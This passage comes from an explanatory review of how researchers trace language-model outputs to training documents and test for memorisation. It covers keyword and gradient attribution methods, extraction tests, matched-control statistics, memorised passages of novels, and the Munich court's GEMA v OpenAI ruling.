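OLMo may also have trained on many of the same strings. One example that both models completed perfectly contains a hash, a long code for checking that a web file has not changed. Nobody can work out such a code from the surrounding text, so OLMo almost certainly trained on it too. Both models also completed a passage from the Bible. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out shared training text, and describe OLMo's accuracy as an upper bound on what a model could predict without training on the string. OLMo's failure to complete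 a string can therefore show that the string is hard to predict, but its success does not show that the string is easy to predict. By this reasoning, the test could remove at most 39% of the list of memorised strings, and the true share may be much lower. Matched controls that neither model had trained on would give a better estimate of what is predictable.

Ghosh and colleagues also offer more reassurance about privacy than their evidence supports. They say that the strings they list contain no sensitive personal information, but a short list of examples can't show that the other strings contain none. One listed string includes a programmer's name and email address, although these come from a public software licence.

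Counterfactual measures can also understate the risk of leakage. In the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, the near-duplicated records had lower counterfactual scores, even though the models reproduced their answers far more closely.

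## Tracing a fact back to documents in the training corpus

Retraining a large model to test each document takes too much compute, so researchers usually have to work with the finished model and its corpus. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which looks for documents that support an output, from contributive attribution, which looks for documents that shaped the model's behaviour. A text search can do corroborative attribution, since it only has to find documents that entail the output. Contributive attribution also requires the model, because it has to estimate which documents were influential. The provenance criterion requires the same documents to support the output and to have shaped the model's behaviour.

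### Searching for text that supports an answer

The standard keyword search, BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. In a search for "Gennaro Pescarolo was born in Naples", the word "Pescarolo" adds far more to a page's score than "born" does. BM25 does not use the model, so it would return the same pages for the fluent model and the redundant-page model.

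Other tools look for exact matches. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built one that searches trillions of tokens of training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Split the model's output into tokens.
2. From each token that starts a word, find the longest run of tokens that also appears in the corpus.
3. Adjust the ends of each match so that it doesn't cut a word in half.
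4. Discard any match that lies inside a longer one.

The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary.

In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". A match shows that the corpus contains those words, so the model had an opportunity to learn them. This is weaker than the "attribution of memorised content" that *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes this process allows, because the model may have learned the fact from a differently worded page or put together a common phrase by itself. The matching text may not even state the fact. If the guessing model writes "Gennaro Pescarolo was born in Naples", the last four words will match pages about many other people.

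Failing to find matching text is weak evidence that a fact was absent from the corpus, because a paraphrase may not match its source word for word. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, which searches for exact matches, on program code after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the only unchanged fragments were short and appeared in many files, and OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

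*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested whether a search can find the source of a fact when the wording gives little help. The researchers further trained nine open models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and asked short questions about them. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but delete or change the facts that answer the questions. Across plain questions and four disguised versions, such as role-play, the best existing search method put a valid source in its top ten 37.3% of the time. A ranking model trained to rank real sources above anti-documents raised this to 52.2%.

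Because the articles are invented, a document that supports an answer is probably where the model learned it. We can't infer this for real facts, and the ranking model does not estimate how training on a document affected the language model.

### Estimating influence from gradients

Estimating influence starts with the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how fast the loss on a text would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

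Imagine a model with only two parameters. The gradient is (3, 1) for Pescarolo's page and (2, −1) for the question about his birthplace with the answer "Naples". A training step of size 0.01 on the page lowers the parameters by 0.03 and 0.01. The first change reduces the loss on the question by 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, and the second increases it by 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, so the loss falls by about 0.05. Multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding the results, which gives their dot product, leads to the same figure: 0.01 × (3 × 2 + 1 × (−1)) = 0.05. In general:

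fall in loss on the question ≈ step size × (gradient of document · gradient of question)

Training on the document makes the answer more likely if the dot product is positive and less likely if it is negative. A method called TracIn adds up these products over several versions of the model saved during training.

Influence functions, which come from statistics, answer a different question. They estimate what would have happened if the document had counted slightly more throughout training and the parameters had settled at new values. The rest of the corpus limits how far each parameter can move. The Hessian, a table of how quickly the gradients change as the parameters move, captures this resistance. If the total loss rises steeply when a parameter moves, one extra document can shift that parameter only a little. Influence functions therefore multiply by the inverse of the Hessian:

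influence = gradient of question · (inverse Hessian × gradient of document)

In the example, suppose the resistance is 6 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, and the two don't interact. The contributions to the dot product were 6 and −1. After the correction they are 6/6 = 1 and −1/0.5 = −2, which add up to −1, so the page now appears to make "Naples" less likely.

The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. This is not true of large neural networks, so the results are only estimates. The full Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate the Hessian and compress each gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.

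Some methods also normalise each gradient, dividing it by its length so that only its direction matters. Without this step, documents with very large gradients, often long and irrelevant ones, tend to rank highly for many questions.

### The first tests of fact tracing

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, proposed fact tracing as a task and built a benchmark for it, FTRACE. For FTRACE-TREX, the part with real facts, they fine-tuned Google's mT5 on about 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples made from Wikipedia sentences, which an existing dataset had labeled with the facts they state. They selected facts that mT5 got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The model should have learned each of these facts from the examples that state it, so a good tracing method should rank those examples highly.

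Each question's score is 1 divided by the rank of the first true source, so it is 1 if a true source comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.1 if it comes tenth. The average over all questions is the mean reciprocal rank. BM25 scored 0.78, while the best version of TracIn scored 0.62, even though TracIn only had to rank a short list that always included the true sources.

Keyword search had an advantage because the questions and sentences used the same names. In the other part of the benchmark, Akyürek and colleagues gave each invented entity several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On that part, TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88.

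The paper also describes a problem called saturation. When a model already predicts a text almost perfectly, the gradient is close to zero, so gradient methods have little to detect. This could matter a lot for the real facts, because mT5's pretraining data included Wikipedia. The model may have nearly known some of the "new" facts before fine-tuning, in which case it did not learn them from the annotated examples.

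*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the network with a linear model and averages the results over several training runs. On FTRACE-TREX, it scored lower than BM25, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42 against 0.77. The researchers then removed training examples and retrained the model to see how many of 50 facts it could still get right. Removing the examples TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 34%, compared with 10% for those BM25 ranked highest and 12% for all the annotated sources.

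Park and colleagues conclude that finding text that supports a statement is a different task from finding the text that caused a model to make it. They suggest that a model might produce a statement by combining two facts, such as that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It might also copy a pattern, learning to call a person from Korea "Korean" from a sentence that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian".

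### TrackStar's search of 365 million passages

Chang and colleagues, whose 8-billion-parameter model was mentioned earlier, extended this comparison to pretraining. Their method, TrackStar, takes the dot product of gradients that have been normalised and corrected with an approximate Hessian. The correction also gives less weight to what the test questions share, such as their template. Without this, the method tends to retrieve passages that resemble the template but are unrelated to the fact.

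They compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers and stored one for each of the 365 million passages in C4, the web collection on which they had trained the model. This index took up 87 terabytes. They then traced 5,415 facts, chosen to include both rare and common ones, and measured two things:

- **Entailment.** Another language model judged whether each passage stated the fact. A manual check found that about one in eight of its judgments was wrong.
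- **Influence.** They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. They averaged this over the top ten passages.

They ran the same tests on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where annotations showed which sentences state each fact.

| Passages chosen by | C4: mean reciprocal rank of entailing passages | C4: change in the answer's probability (points) | Wikipedia: mean reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: change in the answer's probability (points) |
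|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83 | 0.592 | +0.41 |
| Gecko (search by meaning) | 0.636 | +0.54 | 0.620 | +0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11 | 0.365 | +0.90 |
| Annotations | – | – | – | +0.52 |

On C4, BM25's mean reciprocal rank was about twice TrackStar's, but the passages TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's did. Even the Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised it less than TrackStar's passages did.

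Normalisation mattered more than any other correction. With neither normalisation nor the Hessian correction, the mean reciprocal rank on C4 fell to 0.003. Adding normalisation alone raised it to 0.252.

The influence test has two weaknesses. It favors TrackStar over keyword search because it closely matches what TrackStar calculates: a gradient already predicts the effect of one small training step. The test also measures what the model would learn from a passage now, which may differ from what it learned during pretraining. For example, if the model has already learned a fact, training on another sentence that states it has little effect.

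Results on the Wikipedia sentences suggest that this second problem is substantial. For facts the model got right, TrackStar's choices had 2.2 times the effect of the annotated sentences (0.69 points versus 0.32). For facts the model got wrong, and so still had to learn, they had 1.3 times the effect (1.42 points versus 1.10).

### Influential passages that don't state the fact

The passages that TrackStar ranked first show several ways text can support an answer without stating it. The model's answer was correct in the first four examples below. For the Disneyland example, Chang and colleagues traced the correct answer whether or not the model had given it.

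| Answer | Passage ranked first | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa | Biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia | Same first name |
| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch | Family history saying that he was born in Amsterdam | Evidence about the right person |
| The Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany | Listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra | Similar kind of subject |
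| Cadillac began in Detroit | Advertisement for a podcast about comics and games | None apparent |
| Disneyland is named after Walt Disney | Page saying that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw | Same kind of fact |

The answer about Shumye looks like a guess from his name. The second passage on the list was a comment thanking someone for posting a song by Alemayehu Eshete, with "Addis Ababa" in the title. If pages about his namesakes were the only reason for the answer, the model would be like the guessing model. But the list can't prove this, because the model may also have learned where Shumye died, and those pages may only have made the answer more probable.

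The passage about van Scheltema is better evidence. It doesn't state his native language, but it is about him, and it would have supported a different answer if he had been born in Paris. It therefore comes closer to meeting the provenance criterion.

For facts whose subject and object appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages still stated the fact, and another 40% shared at least part of a name with it. Partial name matches were more common for rarer facts, as one would expect if the model was guessing. The passages TrackStar chose also stated the fact more often as models grew larger and trained for longer, so they may do so even more often for today's much more capable models.

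### Why gradient methods miss the source

Text that states a fact may have little influence, or the methods may measure influence poorly. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to find out why the methods fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on invented facts, so the model could have learned those facts only from the documents they wrote.

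In one task, an invented function always returns the same invented symbol. For example, tutorials, test files and other documents might teach that f2 returns v2, and the question is "The output of f2(67) is". The researchers varied how many documents taught each fact. They also added lookalikes, which copy the form of the question and end in the same answer but describe another function. A method's score is its recall. If 50 documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that the method ranks in its top 50.

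As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 90% to below 10%, and that of EK-FAC, a common approximation of influence functions, fell from 70% to 45%. Lookalikes reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25's recall stayed close to perfect because each function had a distinctive name.

Yu and colleagues traced the problem to how the methods score individual tokens. Only a few of the roughly 240 tokens in a document express the fact, and the standard score averages them with the rest. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives a token. If the model predicts v2 with probability 0.99 and some incidental word with probability 0.2, the factors are 0.01 and 0.8, so the incidental word gets 80 times the weight of the token that states the fact. The source therefore becomes harder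 to detect as the model learns the fact better, which is the saturation problem at the level of single tokens.

Repetition probably hurts because a model trained on many descriptions of the same function can predict the answer in each, while the incidental wording still varies. Averaging helps lookalikes because they are only about 12 tokens long, with little irrelevant text to dilute their scores.

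The researchers made two changes. They replaced the usual loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient lacks the factor 1 − p. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. The table shows recall for the simplest method, a plain dot product, with lookalikes and 50 documents per fact.

| | Average of all tokens | Average of the top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
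| Usual loss | 1% | 30% |
| Negative log-odds | 35% | 100% |

Together, the changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods, averaged over all the tasks. They were less successful on a task with invented rules, such as sending suitcases with a red strap to one queue and the rest to another. EK-FAC, the best of the six on that task, averaged only 55% recall, while BM25 found every source.

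### Removing the sources and retraining

Yu and colleagues then returned to FTRACE-TREX, using a smaller version of mT5 and 50 facts with a total of 11,522 annotated source examples. They used each method to select 11,522 training examples to remove, then retrained the model without them, using several random seeds to set the order of the training data.

They also retrained it with nothing removed. These control models got only about 86% of the 50 facts right, although the original model had got them all right. Park and colleagues had measured accuracy against the original model, so their results probably include a similar loss. Retraining with a new seed could explain all of the 10% and 12% drops they reported for BM25's choices and the annotated sources. It could also explain part of TRAK's 34% drop, but not all of it.

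The next table shows drops relative to the control models.

| Examples removed | Share of each fact's sources removed | Drop on the 50 facts (points) | Drop on other facts with the same relation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated sources | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25's choices | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, negative log-odds | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
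| EK-FAC, both changes | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |

Changing the loss made the examples TRAK selected about five times as damaging to remove, so the original method had missed many influential examples. Yet removing every annotated source lowered the model's score by only 9 points. Removing the most damaging set lowered it by 46 points, although that set contained barely a quarter of the sources.

Some of the influential examples seem to teach the model how to answer a type of question. Removing them also hurt its answers about other facts with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces, but barely affected its answers about facts with different relations. This resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment in which biographies of invented celebrities helped a model answer questions about other people. Learning the question type is only part of the explanation, because the removal hurt answers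 on the 50 facts about three times as much as answers on other facts with the same relation.

The small effect of removing the sources does not show that the model could answer without having encountered the facts in training. Retraining started from a version of mT5 that had already trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning may have helped it express facts it had already encoded from the pretraining data, which was not removed. Other sentences in the fine-tuning data may also imply the facts without being annotated.

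### How much of the gap came from weak methods

In the 2024 results, TrackStar retrieved fewer passages that entailed the fact than BM25 did, but the passages it retrieved affected the model more than entailing passages did.

Weak methods clearly contributed to the first. On the invented functions without lookalikes, the two changes raised the average recall of a simplified TrackStar from 14% to 96%. Chang and colleagues had also tried a loss based on log-odds and seen no benefit, but they multiplied its gradient by a factor that turned it back into the gradient of the usual loss.

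On real text, better methods helped much less. In the retraining test, the changes raised the share of sources that EK-FAC found from 17% to 28%, while BM25 found 76%. That closed less than a fifth of the gap between the two, and the figures for TRAK are similar. Weak methods therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap for real facts. However, this estimate comes from one small, fine-tuned model, and Yu and colleagues did not repeat the C4 experiment with the new loss.

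The second finding also held with better methods. Removing the examples they chose did even more damage, while removing the sources still did little. Saturation and a test that favoured gradient methods explain some of the 2024 difference, but text that doesn't state a fact can strongly affect whether a model gives the right answer.

Neither kind of tool can therefore establish provenance on its own. A keyword search can find Pescarolo's page without showing that it affected the answer, and a gradient method can find pages that affected the answer but only mention other people called Gennaro. Using both helps most when they agree on a page. If the search finds the page but the gradient method gives it a low score, the model may have learned the birthplace elsewhere, or it may have learned it so well from that page that almost no gradient is left. If several pages state the fact, the sum of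 their separate scores does not equal the effect of removing them all, as Matlin and colleagues point out.

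## Books reproduced word for word, and when that proves memorisation

Tracing an answer to its source requires the training corpus, which outsiders usually cannot see, but they can still learn something about the source from the output. If a model continues a page of a novel word for word for several lines, it almost certainly trained on that page or a copy of it. Most evaluations of memorisation rely on this inference from what a model reproduces to what it trained on. The inference fails when the model could have produced the words without the page, as the guessing model did with "Naples".

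### Prompting with the start of a passage

The most common test, discoverable extraction, has four steps:

1. Take a passage from the training data and split it into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each.
2. Give the model the prefix as its prompt.
3. Let the model continue by greedy decoding.
4. Count the passage as extracted if the continuation matches the suffix exactly.

The cued model might well pass this test on Pescarolo's page, but the fluent model might fail it, because a model can learn a fact from a page without being able to recite the page.

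Greedy decoding can also miss passages that a model would often reproduce. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a passage for which Pythia 12B produced the first 36 tokens of the suffix correctly, then ranked the correct next token second. Greedy decoding took the top-ranked token and never returned to the text, although the model would have ranked every remaining correct token first if it had continued from the right one. With sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

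Their probabilistic version of the test therefore asks how many attempts a user would need. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the chance of at least one success is p or more:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For the Pythia passage, q is 0.162, so a user needs 17 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

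Instead of making these attempts, testers can feed the prefix and the suffix to the model together and multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the two methods agreed. They do not recommend particular values of n and p, because the acceptable risk depends on the information. Someone trying to steal a credit card number can check each guess elsewhere, so one success in many attempts may be enough.

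### Prompts shorter than the text they produce

Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a different, compression-based test in 2024. A program searches for the shortest prompt, usually gibberish, that makes the model output a target text. The adversarial compression ratio is the number of tokens in the target divided by the number in that prompt, and the model counts as having memorised the target if the ratio is above 1. For example, they found a 4-token prompt that produced the 12-token line "To be or not to be, that is the question", which gives a ratio of 3.

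The reasoning is that a prompt shorter than the text cannot spell out all of it, so the model must supply the rest. But a model can supply some of the rest from its general knowledge of English. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, ran the search on Llama 2 13B with two quotations from athletes:

| Quotation | Could the model have trained on it? | Tokens in target | Tokens in prompt | Ratio |
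|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayne Gretzky on missing the shots you don't take | Yes | 17 | 14 | 1.21 |
| Jalen Brunson at the 2026 NBA Finals | No | 23 | 22 | 1.05 |

Both quotations pass the test, although Brunson spoke years after the model's training ended. The prompt for his remark also contained several words from the remark itself, which the test allows.

This counterexample is weaker than it looks because it relaxes the original condition. Schwarzschild and colleagues require greedy decoding to produce the target exactly. Cooper and colleagues found that prompts the released code marked as successful often failed to do this (11 times in 16 runs), so they required only that the geometric mean of the target's token probabilities be at least 0.9. For a 23-token sentence, this allows a total probability as low as 0.9²³, or about 9%. Their result still shows that a ratio slightly above 1 is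 poor evidence under the relaxed condition. A higher cut-off would separate these two quotations, but testers would need results on many texts the model had never trained on to know where to set it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran controls with random strings of tokens and with sentences from news articles published after training, and their program never compressed either. However, they ran these controls only on Pythia models, while their main results came from other models and concerned famous quotations.

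### Completing a passage after its removal from the training data

Part of the case against treating extraction as evidence of memorisation comes from retraining models without the extracted text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded which ones it continued correctly for another 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed about 152,000 of these openings. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of the completed openings from the data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them.

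Liu and colleagues searched the original data for text resembling a few randomly chosen survivors. They found near-duplicates for every one, such as copies with small differences that the filter had missed. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a completed opening, only about 1% survived, mostly patterns that a model can work out, such as counting in Roman numerals. In a replication with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the memorised texts included many software licences and other boilerplate. Such texts tend to circulate in slightly different versions, which helps explain why the filter missed so many copies.

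The 40% figure is therefore mostly a finding about how hard it is to delete every copy of a text.

In a second experiment, which is harder to explain away, Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for the models to have trained on, including a social media post of about 250 tokens. They created up to 2,000 garbled versions of each text, either by replacing tokens with random ones or by switching letters between upper and lower case, and fine-tuned existing models on these versions alone. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce the post exactly from versions in which half the tokens were random. No version contained the post, but together they determined every word of it, much as the distance records determined that City 50337 was Paris. The post still came from the training data, although a search for matching phrases would have missed it.

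Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object more generally that reproducing a text does not prove a model memorised it. A clever enough prompt can make a model output almost any string, and a model that can add will complete a sum it has never encountered. They trained models on increasingly large sets of 64-token web passages with exact duplicates removed, then prompted them with the first 32 tokens of each passage. With very small training sets, the models completed every training passage. As the sets grew, the success rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate on 10,000 passages the models had not trained on. They conclude that, with enough deduplicated data, all the remaining successful completions are due to generalisation.

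"How Much Do Language Models Memorize?" measures memorisation in bits. If a model gives a text a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, the text can be encoded in about 40 bits using that model. If a reference model trained on much more data would need 100 bits for the same text, the first model has memorised about 60 bits of it. The reference model shows how much of the text was predictable, as the retrained model does in counterfactual memorisation. Using random token sequences, which a model can't predict without memorising them, the paper estimates that models store up to about 3.6 bits per parameter.

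### Whether near-duplicates answer the objection

Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates of training text should count as training text, and that neither team removed them from the text it treated as new. If a model completes a famous line from the US Constitution after researchers delete one version of the line from the training data, the model has most likely memorised another.

This is a good answer to the retraining experiment, but Liu and colleagues had already reported the near-duplicates and used them to argue that exact overlap is a bad definition of what a model trained on. Cooper and colleagues also reject exact overlap. They treat a text as part of the training data if the data contains anything within a chosen distance of it, such as five token changes. That definition doesn't cover the garbled posts, which differ from the original by far more than five tokens.

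The reply also only partly answers Morris and colleagues. Their unseen passages may have included near-duplicates of training passages. If so, some of the completions they attributed to generalisation were memorised. But they also compared passages from the training data with similar passages that were not in it, and at the largest scale, having an exact copy in the training data made almost no difference. An extraction rate from those models would therefore not have been evidence that the models had memorised the passages tested.

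### A test with matched controls

Cooper and colleagues argue that every claim of memorisation needs such a comparison. To show why, they ran a deliberately bad test in which they gave an instruction-following OLMo 2 model 50-token passages and told it to repeat them. The model succeeded on 70.1% of passages from its training data, which would look like massive memorisation on its own, but it also succeeded on 70.6% of passages written after its training.

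Their own test uses matched controls, and works as follows:

1. Fix the model, the way of prompting it, the decoding method and the score, which is usually the probability that the model produces the passage.
2. Collect N controls. These should have the same source, format and length as the passages under test, but the model must not have trained on them or on near-duplicates.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, α, before looking at any scores.
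4. Score the controls and the passage under test in exactly the same way.
5. Calculate the passage's p-value.
6. Conclude that the model memorised the passage if the p-value is no greater than α. Otherwise, draw no conclusion.

The p-value for a passage s is

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

Suppose there are 5,000 controls and α is 0.1%. To count as memorised, the passage must score higher than the fifth-highest control. If three controls score at least as high as the passage, the p-value is 4/5,001, or about 0.08%, which is low enough. If five do, it rises to 6/5,001, or about 0.12%, which is too high.

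The formula works because a passage the model never trained on, if it really is like the controls, is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top five is therefore at most 5/5,001. The tester doesn't have to assume that the scores follow a bell curve or any other distribution. With 5,000 controls, the p-value can never fall below 1/5,001, so supporting a stronger claim requires more controls.

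The guarantee applies to one passage at a time. Someone who tested 5,000 unseen passages at this level should expect about five false claims. A high p-value is not evidence that the model has forgotten or never learned a passage, because another prompt might lead the model to reproduce it.

The test's reliability depends on how closely the controls match the passages under test. If the controls are harder to predict than those passages, the threshold is too low and the test produces false claims of memorisation. Controls that contain training text without the tester knowing raise the threshold, so the test misses memorised passages but makes no extra false claims. Some texts have no close match. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use other detective fiction.

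### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the model had to produce the next 10 or 50 tokens.

| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
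|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Floor as a share of the passages reproduced | 24% | 5% |
| Probability a passage must exceed when α is 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The floor is the false-positive rate that the controls can support. Greedy decoding reproduced 91 controls at 10 tokens, so the floor is (91 + 1)/5,001, or 1.84%. Someone who tested only training passages would have attributed all 7.54% to memorisation, although a model can produce about a quarter as many matches by prediction alone. The floor doesn't identify which of the 377 matching passages the model could have predicted.

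At 50 tokens, greedy decoding reproduced only one control, and that control contained text from before the cut-off. So a model that reproduces 50 tokens of Wikipedia exactly has almost always memorised them.

The last two rows use probabilities instead of a single greedy attempt. A 10-token passage stands out from the controls only if the model is nearly certain to produce it. For 50 tokens, a probability of about one in 110,000 is enough, because the model almost never assigns unseen text even that much. The 50-token test finds a tenth as many matches as the 10-token test, but more than twice as much memorisation. With cleaner controls, it would find slightly more. Cooper and colleagues eventually identified 12 controls that contained older text, and removing them raised the 50-token estimate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest level the controls allow.

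### A memorised passage that nobody could extract

A single book has no population of passages to sample, so Cooper and colleagues used a simpler comparison. They paired four books from Books3, a collection in Llama's training data, with books the same authors published after Llama 3.1 was trained. They removed quotations of earlier works from the newer books, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then moved a window along each book, giving Llama 3.1 70B 50 tokens at a time and calculating the probability of the next 50. The highest probability in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten, was the threshold for the older one.

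| Book in the training data | Newer book by the same author | Threshold | Share of the text above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none |

The result for *Killer Instinct* shows that a model does not necessarily memorise a book in its training data.

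A probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage can be evidence of memorisation, because it works out to an average of about 38% per token (0.38⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻²¹). That is a high success rate for predicting someone else's prose, and no passage in Dan Brown's newer book reached it.

It is still no use to anyone trying to get the passage out of the model. By the formula from Hayes and colleagues, a 95% chance of producing it at least once takes

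n = log(0.05) / log(1 − 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3 / 10⁻²¹ = 3 × 10²¹ attempts

At a thousand attempts per second, this would take 3 × 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 95 billion years, nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues take 100,000 attempts as a realistic limit. To have a 95% chance of being reproduced within that limit, a passage needs a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, an average of 81% per token. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets that threshold word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ.

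The 68.5% figure is less secure than the Wikipedia results. Its threshold comes from the highest score in one control book, which doesn't give a false-positive rate. The control, a newer novel by the same author, is also only an approximate match. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact threshold. When Cooper and colleagues raised it 100,000-fold, 55.6% of the book still passed.

The comparison also can't show which copy the model learned from. *The Da Vinci Code* was a bestseller, and passages from it may appear on many web pages as well as in Books3. This matters a lot when asking whether the model memorised one particular file, but little when asking whether it memorised the novel.

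### What a definition for passages misses about facts

Cooper and colleagues propose to call a passage extractably memorised only if its score clears the threshold set by matched controls and a fixed procedure can produce it, with a probability close to 1, within a realistic number of attempts. The procedure can be a systematic search instead of random sampling. One such search, which took about as much computation as 20 samples, recovered some passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed.

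This definition combines the two criteria. The comparison with controls gives evidence of provenance, and the limit on attempts is a retrieval requirement. Under word-for-word sampling, about 56% of *The Da Vinci Code* passes the comparison with controls but does not meet the limit on attempts.

The retrieval condition is much weaker than the retrieval criterion for facts, because the model has to succeed with only one prompt. That prompt is usually the preceding text, so the cued model could satisfy the definition. A tester could narrow this gap by asking about each fact in several different wordings and keeping the lowest score.

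Memorisation is harder to prove from short answers. When Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B for only the next token, it was right for 65% of training passages and 58% of controls. The answer "Naples" is one or two tokens long. Suppose a tester finds 999 people whose birthplaces appear nowhere in the training data, and the model, guessing from their names, gives the right city a probability of at least 0.9 for 50 of them. If the model then gives Naples a probability of 0.9 for Pescarolo, the p-value is 51/1,000, or about 5%. The model may have learned the birthplace from his page, but one short answer is weak evidence that it did.

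Comparing groups would work better. If the model correctly answered 60% of questions about people in its training data and 15% of questions about well-matched people who were not in it, training on the facts would account for roughly 45 of the 60 percentage points. The tester would not know which correct answers depended on that training.

Controls would also be harder to find for birthplaces than for passages, because a birthplace is new to the model only if no training document states or implies it. A page's date cannot establish this, because the birthplace of someone who became famous last year may have been listed online for decades.

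### Two courts on whether a model contains a work

Litigants now often cite research on memorisation, and in November 2025 two European courts ruled on whether a model can contain a copyrighted work.

In GEMA v OpenAI, Germany's music collecting society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. It argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics in their parameters and could reproduce them almost word for word, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The Munich Regional Court agreed on 11 November. According to the law firm Peterka Partners, the court took nearly identical lyrics in response to simple prompts as evidence that the model had memorised them, and held that this memorisation is itself a reproduction of the work, separate from any copy in the output. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese,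 2025) adds that the exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not training the model.

The court therefore inferred from the model's output what its parameters contained. This inference is reasonable for long stretches of lyrics, and it does not matter which website supplied them, because every copy contains the same work. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a statement that the probabilities of memorised tokens were "often close to 100%". At 99% per token, a run of 50 tokens has a 61% chance of appearing on each attempt, so such lyrics would easily be reproducible within a realistic limit on attempts. A matched control would still be useful for songs, because once a model has produced a chorus, it can predict the repeats.

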